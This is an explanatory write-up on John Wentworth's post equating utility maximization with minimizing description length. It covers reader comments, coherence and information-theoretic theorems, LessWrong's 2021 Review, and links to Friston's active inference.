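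Another commenter asked whether modelling still happens separately, since something has to score the candidate models. Flint had suspected in his original comment that the two parts could be mixed further, but didn't show how. The more serious limitation, which he acknowledged in the same comment, is that the alternative generally needs more computation. He later argued that the best agents can't all separate modelling from planning, because every agent that does has an equally good counterpart that doesn't. That is true only if "good" refers to the final plan and ignores the computation needed to find it. Wentworth's conjecture is about what is likely as the pressure on a system grows, and such pressure may well penalize wasted computation. Flint himself thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

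One of Flint's own examples suggests how that could happen. A computer sends out simple robots each day and copies the ones that do best, which is slow and involves no obvious world model. To speed this up, engineers train a predictor on video from the robots and search for control policies that the predictor rates highly. Their attempt to improve performance has given the computer an explicit model and search.

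Flint also offered possible counterexamples, including a computer running a script that exploits an unknown security flaw to take over machines across the internet. The script steers many distant things without a model or a plan. Another commenter replied that it works only until someone patches the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would look for another flaw. Kwa's wording had left out the requirement that the steering be robust, and Wentworth added it after a reader, Thane, noticed the omission. Natural selection is a harder case because it changes distant environments robustly, though slowly. One commenter thought it has a world model of a kind, because DNA is adapted to the world, but found this the most confusing of the examples. Flint agreed that it is difficult to say where the model and the planning are.

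### From behaviour to information

Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) gives a coherence theorem that needs a notion of time but no resource such as money. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has value. Suppose every state is reachable from every other at each step, and a policy always stays where it is. Starting in state 1, the policy could have ended in state 2 but didn't, so if it is optimal, state 1 must be at least as valuable as state 2. Starting in state 2, the same reasoning gives the opposite inequality. The policy can therefore be optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. This rules out a rock, which always stays where it is, as an optimizer of any other values.

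keith_wynroe objected that the theorem begs the question by assuming an agent that tries to maximize utilities over outcomes. Wentworth replied that he regarded the 2021 post as "an important complement", because it argues that optimization in Flint's and Yudkowsky's sense already amounts to maximizing some utility function over part of the world. Neither result gets beyond behaviour, since the proof of the toy theorem considers only which states a policy ends up in.

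Other work has tried to infer what information a system must have. Wentworth had suspected in 2021 that an optimizer can shorten the world's description only so far without responding to its surroundings. For entropy, a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in the early 2000s makes this exact. Let X be the initial state of an environment, A the action and Y the resulting state. A "blind" policy chooses A without any information about X. Then

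H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution. I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, the average number of bits that seeing one would reveal about the other. If a policy reduces entropy by k bits more than B, its actions must carry at least k bits of information about the initial state.

*Proof Explained*, a post on the theorem, works through a guessing game. A computer draws a five-bit string at random and a player enters one. If they match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it drew. B is 1 bit here. A blind player can reduce the entropy by that much if the computer draws only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, and the player always enters 11111. Suppose instead that a player sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last. Over all 32 strings,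 the entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83. An observer who knew only this could conclude that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, though the player actually has 4. If the computer draws only strings that end in 1, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the lower bound rises to 3 bits.

The proof groups the cases by the action taken. In the cases where the player enters 10111, for example, the player does what a blind policy that always enters 10111 would do, so the entropy over those cases falls by at most B. Averaging over actions gives H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B. Since H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), and H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information, the theorem follows.

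Information alone doesn't make someone a good player. Someone who sees the whole string and enters its exact opposite has all 5 bits of information but never reduces the entropy. The theorem also covers only the reduction of entropy, which is one part of expected code length. *Proof Explained* lists finding a version for expected utility as the first direction for further work.

A commenter tried this with Wentworth's code lengths in place of entropy and ran into a problem. The problem appears with a lock that has 1,024 equally likely combinations, where opening it is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. A thief who knows the combination gains 1, and a blind thief gains 1/1024 on average. But B is based on the initial distribution most favourable to the blind policy, such as one in which the combination is certainly 0000. A thief who always enters 0000 then also gains 1. B therefore equals the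 most that anyone could gain, so no policy can exceed it and the theorem implies nothing about information.

The problem arises because expected utility is linear in the distribution, so the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. No policy can therefore do better than the single best pairing of state and action, which is always available to a blind policy. Entropy isn't linear. Two certain outcomes each have zero entropy, but an even mixture of them has 1 bit, so uncertainty about the initial state adds entropy that a blind policy can't remove.

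The obvious repair, comparing both thieves on the same initial distribution, makes the theorem false for entropy, but a rough version holds for utility. *Proof Explained* gives a counterexample for entropy, using a game that punishes wrong guesses. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound relating KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that a policy that beats the best blind one by Δ must have at least 2.9Δ² bits of information. The thief needs 10 bits, but this bound shows only that at least about 2.9 are necessary.

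A theorem from a 2026 fellowship at Dovetail Research, a group that works on the mathematics of agents, does better by changing the objective. It measures a policy's loss by the KL divergence of a goal distribution from the distribution of outcomes the policy produces, averaged over the states of the environment. For the lock, the best blind loss is 10 bits and the informed thief's loss is 0, so the theorem implies that the thief has at least 10 bits of information about the combination. But this loss can differ sharply from expected utility. A thief who never opens the lock for one combination but always does for the rest has an expected utility of 0.999 and an infinite loss.

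In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider rewards that accumulate over many steps. Their environment has n states and m actions, and the unknowns are the probabilities of moving between states under each action. If all such environments are equally likely in advance, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state. With three states and two actions, this is 3 bits.

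The proof relies on counting policies, each of which assigns an action to every state. With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ policies, and almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

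This gets closer to Wentworth's question, because the policy now carries information about how the world works and not just about its current state. That information is very partial, since even the environment with three states and two actions takes 12 independent real numbers to describe. Harwood and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which showed that an approximate model of the whole environment can be extracted from a policy that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. Their own theorem needs only one goal, but it requires the policy to be exactly optimal and the agent to see the complete state, an assumption that Wentworth's terms exclude. They also make no claim about the form an internal world model would take, and a plain table of the best action in each state carries the full n log₂ m bits.

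## How reviewers and other readers judged the post

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, featuring it for a wider readership. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, announced the choice in the comments. He'd had a similar idea without formalizing it, and he thought he had seen others make similar arguments. So he valued the post as a "clarification and synthesis" and expected people to refer to it often.

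Habryka was also excited by commenter Adele Lopez's suggestion of a possible link to the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, every event has both a probability and an expected utility. Multiplying the two gives a quantity that LessWrong writers call "shouldness". Suppose we plot each event as a point, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its shouldness on the vertical axis. The event's expected utility is then the slope of the line from the origin to that point. If we rotate the points around the origin by a small angle, their probabilities and shouldness change, but the order of the slopes stays the same. The same preferences can therefore be represented by more than one combination of beliefs and desires.

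Alex Mennen didn't see the connection, because shouldness depends on the agent's beliefs, while Wentworth's construction turns utilities into a distribution without using them. The building site example supports his point. If a landowner gives a finished house a utility of 2 and a probability of 1/2, its shouldness is 1. If the builder falls ill and the probability drops to 1/4, the shouldness drops to 1/2. But M2 still gives the house 4/7, because that figure depends only on the utilities and α. Both ideas relate utility to probability, but nobody in the discussion showed that one explains the other.

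Lopez also wondered what a probability means if no agent holds it, which is a fair question about M1. She doubted that the post would help much with teaching human values to an AI, since the hard part is identifying the right values.

### The Review of 2021 posts

In its annual Review, LessWrong asks members whether posts from an earlier year were good and how their authors could improve them. Members nominate posts, review them and then vote, and a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. Members nominated 452 posts from 2021 and reviewed 149 of them, and 238 people voted, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*.

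Wentworth's post received one review, from Leon Lang, an AI safety researcher at the University of Amsterdam who had previously worked on information theory. The organizers paid him $100, the amount they gave for a good-faith effort to evaluate a post or for significant new information, according to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*.

The published ranking, which runs from 0 to 148, nevertheless omits the post. Wentworth's *The Plan* is at 21 and his *Selection Theorems* at 24. According to *The 2021 Review Phase*, members could add reviews even during the final vote, and the organizers announced Lang's prize while they were still asking for more reviews. This makes it less likely that the post was left out because Lang's review arrived too late. At least two other posts with prize-winning reviews, *Creating a Truly Formidable Art* and *Oliver Sipple*, are also missing. The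 reason is unknown, so the omission is not evidence of what voters thought.

### Lang's review

Lang found the post "definitely thought-provoking" and was most interested in its resemblance to generative modelling run in reverse. A generative model learns to imitate data through training, which adjusts the model's distribution q until data from the world's fixed distribution p are probable under it. In Wentworth's post, the agent instead changes the world, and therefore p, while q stays fixed. Both processes reduce the same quantity, −Σ p(x)·log q(x).

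The comparison is helpful, but the two processes have different end points. Training does best when the model matches the data, while an agent that can choose any outcome doesn't end up matching M2, as in the example of the builder who always delivers a house.

Lang said he didn't fully understand why one can always treat the entropy as fixed. His puzzlement was reasonable, since the post supports this claim with one short example, the coin and the die.

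Lang then imagined an agent with a single objective for both learning and acting. It would start by predicting the world it wants, and then make the prediction come true. He asked whether this is what people mean by predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and work to reduce the errors. If it is, he couldn't see why people don't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. He suggested that people might begin by predicting a desirable world and be too poor at revising that prediction to do anything except change the world, but he wasn't sure he believed this.

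In Wentworth's framework, a predictable outcome can still have a long description. Suppose M2 assigns "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" 0.1. Staying in the dark room leads to hunger with certainty, so the outcome has zero entropy, but it takes 3.32 bits to encode under M2. Going out leads to a meal four times in five, which is less predictable but has an expected code length of 0.79 bits, so the agent goes out.

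Eli Sennesh, a researcher in a lab with links to Friston's branch of neuroscience, gave a similar answer in the comments on Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018). He wrote that the brain has built-in expectations about the state of the body, which it can revise only slightly. In a dark room the outside world is predictable, but the signals from an empty stomach become increasingly unexpected. Alexander wasn't satisfied with a related answer from Friston. It seemed to describe people who want to lie in bed as much as possible and get up grudgingly to stay alive, and most people don't behave that way. M2 can avoid this problem by giving short codes to interesting days as well as full stomachs, but then the choice of M2 explains the behaviour, and the principle of minimizing description length explains very little.

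Besides the reversed KL term, Lang noted two missing minus signs. The post gives the code length of a state as log P(x | M), which would make code lengths negative. In 2025 the commenter XelaP found a missing minus sign in the formula for expected code length, and Wentworth corrected it. The other errors were still in the post in October 2025.

The order of the arguments in the KL term can matter greatly. For the builder who always delivers a house, the correct term, D(M1‖M2), is 0.81 bits. The post's version, D(M2‖M1), is infinite, because a half-built house has some probability under M2 and none under M1. The mistake doesn't affect Wentworth's result, because his preceding line of algebra has the right ratio inside the logarithm.

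### The response to the selection-theorem post

The user DragonGod wrote a longer review of Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), which set out the program behind much of this work. DragonGod considered the program the most promising research direction in agent foundations and compared it to the theory of sorting. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and each comparison between two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any method that sorts them by comparing pairs therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer runs it. DragonGod hoped that theorems about selection could give safety guarantees that likewise hold however engineers build an AI system.

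DragonGod questioned whether "agent" is the right category. Coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, don't depend on the path taken and cover every pair of options. Humans don't have such preferences, and the systems that matter most may not be agents in the traditional sense. DragonGod gave the example of a base language model, which is trained only to predict text, and proposed studying "artifacts" instead, meaning anything an optimization process produces, including a sorting algorithm.

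Charlie Steiner questioned whether there is one right way to represent an agent. He asked what would stop him from modelling people sometimes as believing propositions and sometimes as assigning probabilities, if he wanted to. Wentworth answered that the system being modelled limits the choice. For example, if a distribution has two separate peaks, a single best estimate will mislead. He added that someone who insisted on a utility function could compute one as an approximation and work out where it was valid. This gives utility functions a more modest role than the 2021 equivalence might suggest, since the equivalence applies to any utility function, whether or not it describes a person well.

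Other readers contributed examples, including Linda Linsefors, who pointed to a paper she had written with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell. The paper applies learning algorithms designed for problems where only the chosen action matters to problems where the probability of choosing it also matters. Wentworth agreed that their results counted as a selection theorem.

### Whether bits measure anything useful

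The most sustained criticism of the 2021 post came from localdeity, who thought its title was either wrong or true only in a degenerate sense. In localdeity's example, a world has 2^100 possible states, so specifying one takes 100 bits. Someone hates a random quarter of the states (utility 0) and likes all the others equally (utility 1). Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits, so giving this person everything they want shortens the description by less than half a bit.

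Wentworth called this "a feature, not a bug". The saving is small because the target is large, so the person's wishes are easy to satisfy, and satisfying them probably takes very little from other agents. He also thought that compression, unlike utility, makes it meaningful to call a change large or small.

This is hard to reconcile with the free choice of α. Suppose all the states start out equally likely, and the person eliminates the hated quarter. If α is ln 2, a hated state's code is 1 bit longer than a liked state's, and the expected saving is 0.25 bits. If α is 10 ln 2, the saving is 2.5 bits. The 0.42 bits in localdeity's example is Yudkowsky's optimization power, log₂(4/3), which doesn't depend on α. So Wentworth's claim is true of Yudkowsky's measure but false of expected code length.

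Yudkowsky's measure has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't capture how much better one state is than another. In a follow-up, localdeity split the liked states evenly between utilities of 1 and 2, and considered giving the hated ones 0, −100 or −10^100. These preferences are very different, but they rank the states the same way, so Yudkowsky's measure gives the same number of bits for each. Expected code length does reflect how bad the hated states are, though only in units that depend on α.

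Wentworth's suggestion that a large target is easy to hit also needs a qualification. Typing 100 digits of one's choice narrows the possibilities by a factor of 10^100, or about 332 bits. localdeity compared this with making one's net worth exactly a trillion dollars, out of all the whole-dollar amounts from zero to a trillion, which is far harder but takes only about 40 bits. To extend the example, a net worth of at least a billion dollars would take about a thousandth of a bit, because it covers 99.9% of those amounts. This absurd result comes from treating all the amounts as equally likely. If only one person in a million would ordinarily end up with a billion dollars, getting there takes about 20 bits. The number of bits can indicate something about difficulty when the starting distribution reflects what would happen anyway, but not when it comes from a bare count of states.

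localdeity's example of rocks on shelves showed that even a realistic starting distribution doesn't determine how much effort an action takes. localdeity also pointed out that a charged battery has few possible states, while the waste heat from using it has very many. Using the battery to turn a large die to a chosen face can therefore increase the total number of possible states, compared with doing nothing. In localdeity's view, it is easy to construct cases where the shrinking of the state space has little to do with utility or effort, and the idea might be most useful as a first way to classify "a completely alien utility function".

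### Friston and other predecessors

Wentworth ended the post by guessing that Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle, had probably said it all already. Matt MacDermott confirmed in the comments that much of it was there. In Friston's theory of active inference, an agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy. This has two parts:

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln P(o)].

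Here o stands for the agent's observations, and P gives high probability to the ones the agent prefers. The last term, which Friston calls extrinsic value, is Wentworth's expected code length with observations in place of world states. Friston often builds P from a utility function by exponentiating and normalizing, the same way Wentworth builds M2. MacDermott also shared one of Friston's slides, which shows that dropping the information term leaves expected utility.

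The information term can change what an agent does. Suppose a rat can press a lever that delivers food half the time, or look at a sign that tells it which of two equally likely rooms contains a nest. If the code for "food" is 1 bit shorter than the code for "no food", the lever saves half a bit on average. The sign provides no food but gives 1 bit of information. A rat that minimizes expected code length would press the lever, while one that minimizes expected free energy would look at the sign. If food saves 4 bits instead, both would press the lever. So α determines how much food counts relative to information in Friston's version, whereas it never changes the ranking of actions in Wentworth's. An agent that minimizes expected code length may still look at signs, but only when it expects the information to help it reach states with shorter codes.

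The two theories also apply the code to different things. Friston's agent averages over its own beliefs about what it will observe, while Wentworth's M1 belongs to an outside observer and his X can be anything. Someone who wants a friend to be happy could have an M2 about the friend's happiness. A code for observations could cover only signs of that happiness, such as smiles and cheerful phone calls, so convincing fakes would score just as well. Wentworth's version is more general in this respect, because it can include Friston's preferences by letting X be the observations.

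Paul Christiano had stated the equivalence itself on LessWrong in 2018, in the discussion of Alexander's post. Alexander had asked which probability distribution corresponds to maximizing paperclips, and Christiano answered that a world's probability should be proportional to exp(U), so that each extra paperclip makes a world, say, 10% more likely. An agent that wanted paperclips more strongly might double the probability with each one, which corresponds to a larger α.

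The commenter vV_Vv objected with an example that shows why the order of the distributions matters. One state has a utility of 0.001 and the other 0, so the target distribution is almost exactly even. Action A produces the better state 99% of the time and action B 50%. vV_Vv treated each action as a forecast and scored it on outcomes drawn from the target. B scored 0.69 nats and A 2.31 (lower is better, and a nat is about 1.44 bits), although A is plainly the better action. Wentworth's definition instead draws outcomes from the action and takes the code from the target, and A then wins by 0.0005 nats. vV_Vv recognized that reversing the distributions gives the right answer, but objected that inference doesn't normally work that way round. That is true, and Lang later noticed the same reversal.

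Ortega and Braun's version of the formula is older still, but it infers preferences from behaviour, so a builder who always delivers a finished house must assign a half-built one a utility of minus infinity. Wentworth's version allows the builder finite utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

The formula was therefore not new in 2021, and Wentworth didn't present it as new. His contribution was mainly to connect it with Yudkowsky's and Flint's accounts of optimization and to explain it clearly. The clear explanation was worth writing. In the 2018 discussion, a commenter named jamii described questioning Friston in person and then spending days on his papers, where jamii found inconsistent notation and few concrete examples. jamii was leaning toward the view that the work had no real substance.

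### Later references

Habryka's prediction that people would refer to the post was roughly right. By October 2025, LessWrong listed 16 posts that linked to it. Several are Wentworth's own, including *What Is The Alignment Problem?* (2025). The others include *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) and *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024). Commenters have also linked to it when arguing about whether utility functions are a good way to describe agents at all, for example in the December 2022 discussion under *Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers?*
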